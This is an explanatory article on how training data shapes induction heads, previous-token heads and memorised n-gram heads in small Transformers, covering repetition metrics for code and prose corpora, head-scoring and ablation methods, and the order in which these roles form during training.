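# How Training Data Shapes Induction Heads and N-gram Heads in Small Transformers

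## What attention heads in small Transformers can predict

Most current language models are Transformers, a type of neural network. A Transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, small units that move information from earlier words to later ones. After training, individual heads often have recognisable roles. Some copy words from earlier in the text, while others complete phrases that are common in the language. Researchers study small Transformers partly to find out how these roles arise from the training text.

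### Next-token prediction and the parts of a head

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every position in a text it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far, and the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next:

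loss = − average of log p(next token | all tokens before it)

If the next token is "cat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position is 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.7. The training text affects the weights only through the average loss across positions, so a pattern that slightly improves many predictions can matter as much as one that greatly improves a few.

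Most work on the roles of attention heads uses the description of the Transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies attention-only Transformers, which lack the feed-forward (MLP) layers that hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters. In this description, every position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each head reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its output back, so the residual stream is always the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns this sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

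A single head uses only a small part of this space, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. Two heads can therefore write to the same position without interfering with each other, and a later head can read one head's output without the other's.

The computation inside a head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines where the head attends. The current position supplies a query vector, every position up to and including the current one supplies a key vector, and the dot product of query and key gives a score. Softmax converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The output-value part determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, then:

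attention from i to j ∝ exp( (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) )

output at i = sum over j of (attention from i to j) × W_O W_V x_j

The head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It uses W_Q and W_K only to compute the attention weights, and W_V and W_O only to compute the information it moves, so researchers can examine where the head attends separately from what it moves.

### From bigrams to the induction circuit

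What a model can learn depends on how many attention layers it has. A model with no attention layers cannot move information between positions, so it predicts the next token from the current token alone. At best, it can approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token in the training corpus. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. The direct path from embedding to unembedding remains in deeper models, where it supplies whatever bigram statistics the heads do not cover.

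One attention layer adds skip trigrams, which are patterns of the form A … B C, where an earlier token A and the current token B together make C more likely. A head's query-key part links B to A, and its output-value part links A to C. Because these links are separate, a head cannot store each three-way combination independently. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they multiplied out the weights of their one-layer models.

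They also found that 10 of 12 heads in one model mostly copied, meaning that their output-value parts raised the probability of whatever token the head attended to. This is a crude way of using the context. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next according to corpus statistics, and makes them more likely. In the text "the cat sat . the", a one-layer head may attend from the last "the" to "cat" because "cat" is a plausible word after "the". It would do the same in "a cat sat . the", where "cat" has never followed "the", because the key at "cat" contains the token "cat" and perhaps its position, but nothing about the token before it.

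A second layer removes that limit. Given "the cat sat . the", two heads working in sequence can use the earlier "the cat" to predict that "cat" comes next.

The first is a previous-token head in layer one. At every position, it attends to the token just before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. After "the cat" is processed, the position of "cat" holds the identities of both "cat" and "the", in different directions of the space. The second is the induction head in layer two. Its query comes from the current token, a later "the", and its keys come from the previous-token identities that the first head wrote.

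| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Does the mark match the current "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start-of-text marker | none | no |
| 1 | the | start-of-text marker | no |
| 2 | cat | the | yes |
| 3 | sat | cat | no |
| 4 | . | sat | no |
| 5 | the (current) | . | no |

Only position 2 matches. If a match scores 5 and a mismatch 0, softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5), or about 97%. The output-value part then reads the identity of "cat", which is also stored at position 2, and adds a vector that raises the logit of "cat". If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the start marker and contribute almost nothing.

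The link between the two heads is an instance of K-composition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as the case in which a head's W_K reads from a subspace that an earlier head wrote to. In the example, W_K at position 2 reads the mark "the" and not the token "cat". The attention score from position i to position j then has roughly the form

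score(i, j) = token_i · W · token_(j−1)

where W gives high values when the two tokens are the same. The shift from j to j−1 is the whole trick: the head compares the current token with the token before each candidate, and so lands on the token after the earlier occurrence. Two other forms of composition exist. In Q-composition an earlier head's output changes the query, and in V-composition it changes the content that the later head moves.

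Elhage and colleagues measured composition by multiplying the matrices of a first-layer and a second-layer head and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the separate matrices. In their two-layer model, the important connection was K-composition with a previous-token head. They later found a bug in their software and corrected their diagram of these measurements. The corrected diagram keeps that connection but shows more composition overall, and two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit in the table is therefore the minimal version, and trained models often have a more complex one. OpenAI's GPT-2 contains the standard kind of pair, and *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one made up of previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, which passes positions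 between heads through Q-composition.

The induction circuit does not depend on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though corpus statistics can't help predict random tokens. Olsson and colleagues used this behaviour to define induction heads as heads that, on a repeated random sequence, attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

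Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer model can solve the task only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the text. They define size as the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of numerical precision. A two-layer model can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the text is long. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) also shows that two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers are enough.

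The proof by Sanford and colleagues uses a text containing k arbitrary bits, with a question mark before one of them and another at the end. The correct final prediction is the marked bit, the one after the first question mark. Suppose Alice knows the bits and Bob knows which one is marked. In a single layer, each position contributes separately to a head's weighted average, so Alice can add up her bits' contributions and send Bob the totals in a message whose length is proportional to the model's size. Bob adds the contributions of the remaining tokens and finishes the computation to get the marked bit. But Alice must send at least k bits for Bob to be able to recover whichever one is marked, so the model's size must grow with k.

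This result describes how the required model size grows with context length, so it does not necessarily rule out a one-layer solution at the scale of the models in question. Eight heads, 256 dimensions and 16 bits of precision multiply to about 33,000, well above a context of 1,024 tokens. Trained models provide more direct evidence at small scale. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models but not in their one-layer models.

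### Two meanings of "n-gram head"

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and the literature uses "n-gram head" or similar names for two quite different things.

The first is a memorised n-gram head, which stores in its weights sequences that are common across the training corpus, including skip n-grams, which have a gap in them. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, call these multigram heads. They found them alongside previous-token and induction heads in a two-layer model trained on ordinary text. The sequences they report are typically three or four tokens long, and include "prevent … from" and "keep … safe". Some of these heads specialise in closing brackets and quotation marks. The skip-trigram heads of a one-layer model belong to the same family.

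The second is an in-context n-gram head, a higher-order induction head that matches several preceding tokens against the current context before it copies. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found one in an eight-layer Transformer with one head per layer, trained on strings from randomly generated artificial languages. The heads in layers two and three each attend to the previous token, so together they give every position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer five then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens, so on a text of the form A B C … A B it attends to C. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows by construction that two layers can be enough for such matching at any order.

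Such a head estimates probabilities by counting within the text at hand. For a match on two tokens the estimate is

p(C | A B) = (times A B C has occurred in this context) / (times A B has occurred with a token after it)

An ordinary induction head does the same with a match on only one token. Strict counting is an idealisation. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that these circuits can also give some weight to partial matches.

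A short text separates the roles. Suppose that the model has reached the end of

"prevent fires today . fight fires tomorrow . prevent fires"

and that each head acts alone.

| Head | What it uses | Token it favours next |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised n-gram head | "prevent … from" is common in the corpus | "from" |
| Induction head | "fires" has occurred twice before | "today" and "tomorrow", half each |
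| In-context n-gram head, two tokens | "prevent fires" has occurred once before | "today" |

The induction head splits its prediction evenly if it attends equally to all earlier occurrences, as in *How Transformers Get Rich*. Under Sanford and colleagues' definition, it uses only the most recent occurrence and predicts "tomorrow".

Removing the first two sentences of the text leaves the other two heads with nothing to copy, but the memorised n-gram head still predicts "from". Replacing "prevent" and "fires" with invented words throughout leaves the memorised head with no stored sequence to apply, but doesn't change the predictions of the other two.

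Terminology differs between studies. Wang and colleagues count every n-gram that repeats within a context as an induction pattern, whatever its length. They would therefore class the heads that Akyürek and colleagues call n-gram heads under induction rather than multigrams.

### The question about the training data

Predicting from memorised n-grams and copying from the context both lower the loss on ordinary text, but they rely on different kinds of repetition, and a corpus can have a lot of one and little of the other. Memorising an n-gram helps when it appears in many documents, even if only once in each, whereas copying helps when token pairs recur within a single context, even if no other document contains them.

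A small model also has few heads to divide between these uses. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, most heads took part in little composition and worked roughly as skip-trigram heads. They speculate that a couple of induction heads took the place of some skip-trigram heads that would otherwise have formed in the second layer. Explaining what in the data makes a head take one role rather than another requires identifying a measurable property of the text, such as how often token pairs recur within a context, and showing that changing it changes the heads.

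Architecture, as well as training data, affects whether induction heads form. One-layer models form none on text that produces them in two-layer models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect at a much larger scale. It counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 4 where a separate component for copying was built in.

The same count indicates that induction heads still function in models far larger than those in which Elhage and colleagues discovered them. Researchers still look for the cause in small models, where it is practical to examine and remove every head and to retrain the model on altered text. The evidence is therefore stronger for small models. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most of a model's use of context as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but mainly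 correlational in large models.

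## Counting repetition in code and in prose

Before training any model, researchers can count the patterns in a corpus and work out which of them a head could use. They need only the text and its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. For induction heads, the relevant counts are how often a token recurs within a context and how often the same token follows it again.

### Repetition frequency and repetition reliability

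Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, turn these counts into two numbers. Repetition frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Repetition reliability is the share of those recurring tokens that have the same successor as before. For a context of N tokens:

frequency = (1/N) × sum over tokens w of max(count(w) − 1, 0)

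reliability = (sum over adjacent pairs b of max(count(b) − 1, 0)) / (sum over tokens w of max(count(w) − 1, 0))

Subtracting one leaves out the first occurrence, when there is nothing to copy yet. Aoyama and colleagues work through a context of ten tokens:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E | F | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it occurred before? | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
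| Same successor as before? | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | no | yes | no |

Four of the ten tokens repeat an earlier one, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5. Of the other two, B is now followed by E instead of C, and F has no successor because the text ends there.

The product of the two numbers, here 0.2, is the share of tokens that complete a recurring pair. The product alone can mislead, because a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.5 gives the same product as a frequency of 0.5 with a reliability of 0.1. Copying fails half the time in the first case and nine times out of ten in the second. Aoyama and colleagues found that the formation of induction heads depends more on reliability than on frequency.

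The two invented lines below, each 20 tokens long, illustrate the counts. Each word or symbol counts as one token, and capitalization doesn't matter.

- Prose: "The court held that the lease had ended and that the tenant owed the landlord rent for two months."
- Code: `if (price[i] < best) { best = price[i]; break; }`

| | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring tokens | "the" three times, "that" once | `best`, `price`, `[`, `i`, `]` and `;`, once each |
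| Frequency | 4/20 = 0.20 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Recurring pairs | "that the" | `price [`, `[ i` and `i ]` |
| Reliability | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The only recurring pair in the prose line is common throughout English, so a model could predict it from what it learned in training, without using the earlier occurrence. *Structural Inference* (2025), which examines how the heads of a small Transformer respond to shifts in the data, therefore uses a stricter count. A recurring pair qualifies as an induction pattern only if its second token follows its first less than 5% of the time in the Pile, a large corpus of web text, code, scientific papers and other sources. The rule also excludes pairs that contain very common tokens such as "the" and "and". Under this rule, the prose line has no induction pattern, while `price [` would probably still qualify, because a bracket rarely follows "price" in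 general text.

### How context length and tokenisation change the counts

Aoyama and colleagues measured both quantities in four training corpora. CC-100 and FineWeb consist of web pages, while Dolma and the Pile combine several kinds of text. With the tokeniser of GPT-2, the averages were:

| Corpus | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Frequency, 1,024 tokens | Reliability, 1,024 tokens |
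|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Longer contexts raise both numbers because each token has more earlier tokens to match. More than 95% of chunks of 16 tokens or fewer contained no recurring pair, whereas almost all natural texts of 1,024 tokens contain at least one. Counts therefore need to use the same context length as the model.

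The Pile is the most repetitive of the four corpora at every length, and it also varies most from one sequence to the next. Its code may be partly responsible, but Aoyama and colleagues did not count its sources separately. They suspect the corpora differ because of the kind of text they contain rather than document length, since documents in Dolma are longer on average.

Tokenisation matters because most tokenisers split rare words into pieces. If a tokeniser splits a rare surname into four pieces and the name appears twice, the second appearance adds four recurring tokens, and the first three are certain to have the same successor as before. If the name were a single token, it would add only one recurring token, which any word could follow. Splitting words should therefore raise reliability more than frequency, and the counts for CC-100 are consistent with this. At 64 tokens, switching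 from the LLaMA-3 tokeniser (a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens) to the T5 tokeniser (about 32,000) raises frequency from 0.17 to 0.19 and reliability from 0.06 to 0.09.

Indentation complicates the count for code. The GPT-2 tokeniser generally splits a run of spaces into single-space tokens, while the Pythia tokeniser has dedicated tokens for runs of various lengths, as *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) notes. Under the formulas above, eight single-space tokens in a row count as seven recurring tokens and six recurring pairs, although they contain nothing worth copying. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that immediate repeats should not count in principle, but include them because they are infrequent in real data. That assumption is doubtful for indented code. In four-token windows, the Pile has a frequency of 0.081 with the GPT-2 tokeniser and 0.008 with LLaMA-3's. Runs of spaces are a likely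 reason for this tenfold difference, which does not appear in the other three corpora.

### Predictability of code and natural language

Research on code has mostly measured entropy in bits per token, which is the training loss computed with base-2 logarithms. Each one-bit reduction doubles the geometric mean of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token.

Hindle and colleagues began this comparison in 2012 with *On the Naturalness of Software*. They trained n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it, on ten Java projects and on English text, and tested them on a random tenth of the lines. Cross-entropy on English fell from about 10 bits per token with single-token frequencies to under 8 bits with 10-grams. On Java it fell below 2 bits in some cases. In both languages, most of the improvement came from increasing n to three or four.

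These figures do not separate memorised patterns from copying. Because Hindle and colleagues held back random lines, a model could learn from other lines of the same file it was tested on. They found that every project was easier to predict from its own code than from another project's, so the regularity goes beyond Java's grammar. Ubuntu software showed a similar pattern. A model needed 3 to 4.5 bits within an application area, such as mail or graphics, and 5 to 5.5 bits across areas.

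A cache makes the separation clearer. It is a second n-gram model that counts only recent text, and its predictions are mixed with those of the model trained on the corpus:

p(next token) = λ × p_corpus(next token) + (1 − λ) × p_cache(next token)

A cache does roughly what an idealised in-context n-gram head does, so the drop in entropy from adding one is an estimate of how much copying from the context improves prediction beyond what memorised n-grams achieve. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) measured this drop with a 5,000-token cache on corpora of roughly 13 to 19 million tokens.

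| Language | Bits below English, trigram model | Bits gained from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Ruby | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Clojure | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Haskell | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| German | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Spanish | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| English | – | −0.2 |

All five programming languages gain more from the cache than any of the natural languages does. Among the programming languages, Java is the most predictable without a cache and gains the least from one, while Clojure gains the most.

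Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, found a larger gain for Java, where a cache of the current file reduced entropy from 5.3–5.5 bits to 3.3–3.4 bits. They attribute such gains to scope. A programmer introduces a local variable, uses it repeatedly within one function and may never use it elsewhere.

However, some of this repetition extends beyond the file. When Hellendoorn and Devanbu gave greater weight to files in nearby directories, the model reached 2.9 bits without a cache, and adding the cache lowered that only to 2.2 bits. Names shared across a project account for much of the apparent benefit of the cache. For a small Transformer that processes one file at a time, copying within the file may still be the best way to predict those names.

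Ordinary prose also repeats itself within a document, so the table probably overstates how far code differs from it. Casalnuovo and colleagues took their English sample from the One Billion Word benchmark, whose compilers shuffled its sentences. Neighbouring sentences usually come from different articles, so a cache has little repetition to exploit. Shuffling may not be the whole explanation, because Tu and colleagues had earlier reported no gain for English either. But *Cacheback* (2025) cites speech-recognition work from the 1990s in which caches cut perplexity by 38% to 50%. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy, so this is a reduction of 0.7 to 1 bit per token.

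Researchers also disagree about how much of code's predictability comes from its grammar. According to *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?* (2019), most of the gap between code and English disappears without semicolons, braces and similar syntax, leaving code only slightly more repetitive than technical English. Casalnuovo and colleagues removed keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and function words and punctuation from English, and still found that longer sequences repeat more in code. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that the removal widened the gap from about 2–5 bits to 4–8 bits.

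The choice of English text explains part of this conflict. Casalnuovo and colleagues compared code with general English, but they also found technical and legal English about as repetitive as code. Removing function words also removes some of the easiest predictions in English, which would widen the gap. Head formation depends on the full text, because a Transformer trains with the semicolons and braces in place. However, these tokens encourage memorising patterns more than copying.

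Entropy per token also depends on how much text each token covers. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced the corpus, avoids this problem by measuring bits per byte. A model trained on the Pile scored 0.56 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 1.00 on web text, so code is easier to predict even after allowing for its shorter tokens.

### Memorisation, copying and nested brackets

The corpus studies involve three properties that favour different head roles:

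| Property | How to measure it | Role it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability across the corpus | Entropy under an n-gram model trained on other documents | Memorised n-gram head |
| Repetition within a document | Frequency and reliability without common pairs, or the gain from a cache | Induction head |
| Nested delimiters | Number of closing brackets and quotation marks, and how deeply they are nested | Bracket-matching head |

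Predictability across the corpus depends on the training text as well as the text being predicted. A model trained on CC-100 scored 1.65 bits per byte on GitHub code, while the Pile-trained model scored 0.56 on the same code. The repetition within the test files was the same for both models, so the difference must come from training. The CC-100 model was trained on little code, so it had little chance to memorise common code sequences. It may also have learned to copy less well, because CC-100 contains less repetition than the Pile.

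Nesting does not require repetition. In the sequence `( [ { } ] )` no token occurs twice, so the repetition frequency is zero and an induction head has nothing to copy. Each closing bracket is still predictable from the most recent bracket left open. A memorised pair such as `{ }` is enough when the closing bracket directly follows the opening one, but other tokens usually separate them, and the model must then track which brackets are still open.

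*Structural Inference* counts both delimiters and induction patterns in 20,000-token samples from each dataset. It identifies delimiters by the token alone, so the count measures how many brackets a text contains but not how deeply they are nested. Closing delimiters appeared much more important than opening ones for its model.

A single token can belong to several of these categories. In the code line above, the second `]` completes the pair `i ]`, which has already occurred in the line. It also completes `[ i ]`, a common sequence in code, and closes an open bracket. The model could use any of the three to predict the token, so a low loss there does not show which one it uses. Other tokens in the line are more informative. At the first `]`, there is no earlier pair to copy, but the model can still use the common sequence or the open bracket. At the second `[`, which follows `price`, only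 copying gives a strong prediction.

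## Identifying the heads in a trained model

To find which roles the heads in a given model have learned, researchers measure where each head attends, then disable heads one at a time and see which predictions get worse. Counting patterns in a corpus only shows which roles would lower the loss.

### Scores for previous-token and induction heads

Three scores identify the heads of the induction circuit. All of them use random tokens, to rule out attention based on corpus statistics. Suppose the input is a random block of four tokens, repeated once:

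| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | lamp | seven | river | blue | lamp | seven | river | blue |

At position 6, the second "seven", a previous-token head attends to position 5. An induction head attends to position 3, because "river" followed the first "seven". Let a(i → j) be the attention from position i to position j, and L the length of the block. Then:

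previous-token score = average over positions i of a(i → i − 1)

prefix-matching score = average over positions i in the second copy of a(i → i − L + 1)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over 100 positions would score about 0.01 on either.

Implementations of the previous-token and prefix-matching scores vary. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured previous-token attention only at the last token of 10,000 random sequences. For prefix matching, they used 128-token sequences in which one token, A, was followed by B in the first half and appeared again in the second. They describe the score as attention to the first A, but an induction head attends to B. This is probably an error in the description, since the heads they identify as induction heads score high. Olsson and colleagues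 also corrected their wording of the definition after publication. Anyone reusing a published score should check in the code which position it counts.

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, and the copying score measures how much the head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to. To compute the copying score, Olsson and colleagues multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix, which gives its direct effect on every logit. They then subtract the mean, since adding the same constant to all logits doesn't change the predicted probabilities, and take the value for the attended token. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads have high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and make it less likely, so they are not induction heads.

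Neither score has a natural cut-off. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum in which a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. They mistakenly left the start-of-text marker out of their copying test, so some heads that match prefixes on real text scored anomalously low.

A high score also doesn't measure how much of a head's behaviour the label describes. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this on two-layer attention-only models by replacing a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measuring how much of the loss difference between the intact and the ablated head this recovered. For the previous-token head, a pattern that attended only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attended to exact one-token matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about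 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%. The label "previous-token head" therefore describes nearly all of where that head attends, while "induction head" leaves out about a quarter of what the attention pattern contributes.

### Ablating a head

Random sequences can't reveal memorised n-gram heads, because they contain none of the n-grams that such heads store. For these heads researchers use ablation on real text. In mean ablation they average the head's output over a dataset and substitute this average at every position. The head then still contributes its usual constant amount, but nothing that depends on the text at hand. The effect on each token is

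ablation effect = loss with the head replaced − loss with the head intact

Wang and colleagues compared mean ablation with zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, and resampling ablation, which substitutes the head's output on a different text. The three methods gave similar results over the course of training, although one head's curve had a peak only under zero ablation. Resampling separated the roles most clearly, but the advantage was small, and Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for most of their work.

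The measured effect of ablating a head includes any disruption to later heads that depend on its output. For example, disabling a previous-token head removes the information about preceding tokens that the induction head uses, so the loss rises on tokens that the induction head would have copied. But if two heads can make the same prediction, disabling one of them may have little effect.

Overlap between mechanisms can also distort summary measures. Olsson and colleagues define an in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from a long context. Ablating most heads other than induction heads appeared to improve this score. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either stored statistics or the context, so the context matters more when ablation damages the stored statistics,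 even though the model as a whole gets worse.

### Sorting the most affected tokens

Wang and colleagues developed a procedure that uses ablation to label every head in a model. Their Transformer has two attention-only layers with eight heads each, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a context of 1,024 tokens and about 3 million parameters. They trained it on a subset of the Pile for about 50,000 steps, with 100 sequences per step and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens.

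The researchers ablated each head on 100,000 samples of training text and kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They then checked each token against four patterns in a fixed order and took the first match as the explanation. Some of these checks also used the token the head attended to most strongly.

| Order | Pattern | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Induction | The next token completes a sequence that occurred earlier in the context, and attention peaks on the first B (induction head) or the second A (previous-token head) |
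| 2 | Bracket pair | The next token closes an earlier opening bracket, and everything between the two is properly nested |
| 3 | Skip n-gram | The sequence matches an entry in a prepared list |
| 4 | N-gram | The stretch from the most attended token to the next token occurs at least twice among the affected tokens |

In "prevent fires from", the token "from" fails the induction test if "fires from" has not occurred before. It also fails the second test, because it does not close a bracket. It then counts as a skip n-gram because the prepared list contains "prevent … from".

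A head's label is the pattern that explains the largest share of its tokens, even if that share is well below half. Wang and colleagues first separated out the previous-token and induction heads, which Hoogland and colleagues had already identified by their scores, and the current-token head, which attends almost entirely to the current position. They classed the other eleven as memorised n-gram heads. The table lists each head as layer:head, with both numbers counted from zero.

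| Head | Role | Typical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Memorised n-grams | Prepositional phrases, such as "Chamber of Commerce" |
| 0:1 | Previous token | Supports copying, especially of proper nouns |
| 0:2 | Memorised n-grams | Tokens after a closing parenthesis |
| 0:3 | Memorised n-grams | Various |
| 0:4 | Previous token | Supports copying, especially of dates and runs of spaces |
| 0:5 | Current token | Unclear |
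| 0:6 | Memorised n-grams | Tokens after a closing quotation mark |
| 0:7 | Bracket matching | Nested brackets, starts of sentences |
| 1:0 | Memorised n-grams | Prices, "first-ever", "years ago" |
| 1:1 | Memorised n-grams | Proper nouns, "than" after "more" |
| 1:2 | Memorised n-grams | Dates, starts of sentences |
| 1:3 | Bracket matching | "neither … nor", "Why … ?", "N.A.S.A." |
| 1:4 | Memorised n-grams | "prevent … from", "Associated Press" |
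| 1:5 | Bracket matching | Brackets, braces and quotation marks |
| 1:6 | Induction | Copied tokens, especially those typical of code |
| 1:7 | Induction | Copied tokens |

The labels fit some heads much better than others. Bracket pairs explain 98% of the affected tokens for head 1:5, but only 43.2% for 1:3 and 23.4% for 0:7. For 0:7, the automatic tests leave 61% unexplained. When Wang and colleagues read those tokens, they found many cases the tests had missed, including quotation marks that their rule had misclassified and text in capitals set off by runs of spaces. Most of the others seemed to be skip n-grams. The induction test explains 48.1% of the tokens for each of the two induction heads. Inexact matches may account for some of the rest, since Scherlis found that the induction heads in the Redwood models also copy tokens similar in meaning to the attended one.

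Wang and colleagues also use "bracket matching" broadly, for any construction whose first part calls for a second, such as "both … and", "most … ever", or a question word with its question mark. Head 1:3 mainly handles these constructions, along with one style of quotation mark, so it depends on English prose at least as much as on punctuation. Head 1:5 is the better place to look for an effect of nested code.

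The order of the tests also affects the shares. The induction test's condition on attention prevents some misclassification, because a head that attends to an opening bracket fails the test even if the closing bracket also completes a recurring pair. The bracket test has no such condition. In code, a head might predict the last token of `[i]` only because it has stored that three-token sequence, but the token would count as a bracket pair because the bracket test comes before the n-gram test. The shares can therefore overstate bracket matching and understate memorisation, particularly in text with many short brackets.

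The list of skip n-grams introduces another bias. Wang and colleagues compiled its phrasal verbs, such as "keep … safe" and "let … go", by reading through affected tokens, and they expect the list misses quite a few patterns. The procedure classifies a phrase missing from the list as an n-gram or as unexplained. A list made for news and web text would also miss the set constructions of a programming language, so a model trained on code would need a new list.

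Several heads have more than one role. Head 1:3 gets 43.2% of its tokens from bracket pairs and 32.6% from skip n-grams, so a moderately longer list could have changed its label. Skip n-grams are the main category for head 1:4, at 43.6%, but elsewhere in the paper Wang and colleagues count this head among those that deal almost entirely with n-grams.

The procedure also selects only extreme cases. If each of the 100,000 samples fills the context, together they contain about 100 million tokens, so the 1,000 worst affected tokens are one in 100,000. These tokens show where a head is indispensable. The head might also slightly improve millions of other predictions. Those could have shaped its training more, but the procedure would not detect them.

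Wang and colleagues made one check that does not rely on pattern lists. They estimated each head's refined local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the head's weights. They tracked this coefficient throughout training and grouped the resulting curves with four standard clustering algorithms. With three groups in the first layer, two of the algorithms exactly separated the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the five memorised n-gram heads. In the second layer, most of the algorithms separated the two induction heads from the rest, and with four groups, heads 1:3 and 1:5 formed their own group. The coefficient is also higher for memorised n-gram heads that have stored more distinct sequences (r² of about 0.8 in each layer). These results support the broad division into roles, although Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye.

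### The order in which the roles form

The sixteen labels describe the model at the end of training. Hoogland and colleagues followed the same training run from the start and divided it into five stages. They estimated the local learning coefficient of the whole model and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, rather than defining the stages by what the heads do. They then looked for changes in behaviour within each stage.

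| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learns bigram statistics |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token scores rise in heads 0:1 and 0:4 |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Prefix-matching scores rise in heads 1:6 and 1:7 |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

By the end of the first stage, the model's predictions come close to the bigram frequencies of the training text. Their cross-entropy against those frequencies is only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. Removing positional information makes a negligible difference until about step 900.

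To track n-grams in the second stage, Hoogland and colleagues needed a list of common ones. They took the vocabulary of the GPT-2 tokeniser, which was built by merging frequent pairs, and split each entry with their own, smaller tokeniser. "Linux", for example, becomes L/in/ux. For each length n they took 1,000 such sequences and calculated

n-gram score = loss at position n of ordinary text / loss on the last token of the common n-grams

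The ratio accounts for the model's general improvement at using context. It rises sharply in the second stage for sequences of three and four tokens. Because most GPT-2 tokens are words or parts of words, the score mainly measures how well the model completes words and is less informative about phrases such as "prevent … from".

The induction circuit forms later, in the fourth stage. As the prefix-matching scores rise, the in-context learning score falls, and the model starts to predict the pieces of an unusual name such as D/urs/ley once the name has appeared. The two induction heads form at different times. Wang and colleagues ablated each in turn and found that head 1:7 starts contributing to the in-context learning score several thousand steps before head 1:6.

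Bigrams, skip trigrams and induction appear in order of the number of layers they need, which is zero, one and two respectively. This order is also what one would expect if the model learns the easiest patterns first. However, the heads that later become previous-token and induction heads begin to compose during the second stage, before induction is visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. Text seen thousands of steps before an induction head's prefix-matching score rises may therefore have helped to form that head.

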